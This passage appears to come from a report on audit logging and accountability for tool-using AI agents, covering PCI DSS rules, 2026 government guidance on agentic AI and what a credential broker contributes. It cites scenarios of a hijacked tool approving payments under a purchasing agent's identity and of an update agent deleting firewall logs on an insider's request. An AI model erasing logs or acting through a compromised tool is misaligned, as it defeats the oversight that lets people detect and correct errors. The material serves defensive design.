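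PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires a business to log every individual's access to card data. Each entry must give the user, the type of event, the time, the outcome, where the request came from and what it affected. The business must protect the logs from alteration, review the most important ones daily and keep them for at least a year. It may use shared accounts only as an exception, and must still be able to attribute every action to one person.

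The hosting service's entry for `vol-77` would not meet that last rule on its own, because it names only the broker. It would come close to meeting it if combined with the other two logs. But the standard's list of fields doesn't include the instruction behind a request or a chain of agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* attributes this omission to rules written for one application and one transaction at a time.

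Newer guidance addresses agents directly. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint advice on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs and hidden reasoning can make it hard to establish which one caused an error. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments as that agent. The logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection.

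A broker helps with some of the agencies' recommendations on accountability more than others:

| Recommendation | What a broker contributes |
|---|---|
| Give each agent its own cryptographic identity and refuse unregistered agents | It can check the identity, but the outside service may still see a shared credential |
| Keep agents where they can't write to logs | Its own log meets this if it is outside the sandbox |
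| Keep a unified log of all exchanges between agents | Little, unless the agents' messages pass through it |
| Let agents delegate only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what | It can enforce this for the credentials it issues |
| Hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it | It can hold requests to outside services, but not commands in the sandbox |
| Compare several independent monitoring systems | Its log is one of them |

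In the example given with the advice about deleting logs, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its broad write access allows it to.

The agencies also want organisations to decide in advance who is legally accountable for an agent and who is responsible for its errors. Managers have to make these decisions because the answers cannot be worked out from a log. The guidance is not legally binding, but Zhao notes that the EU's AI Act will require automatic event logs for high-risk AI systems, starting on 2 December 2027 for one group of uses, and that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

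The agencies advise monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory and the agent's internal reasoning. Following that advice in full would create a very large and sensitive archive. The agencies acknowledge that much of the material is repetitive and hard to search, and they recommend storage-efficient logging. A company could keep the broker's short entries for every request and the full content only for risky ones, such as payments and deletions. It would then have less evidence to examine if a request that seemed harmless turned out to matter.
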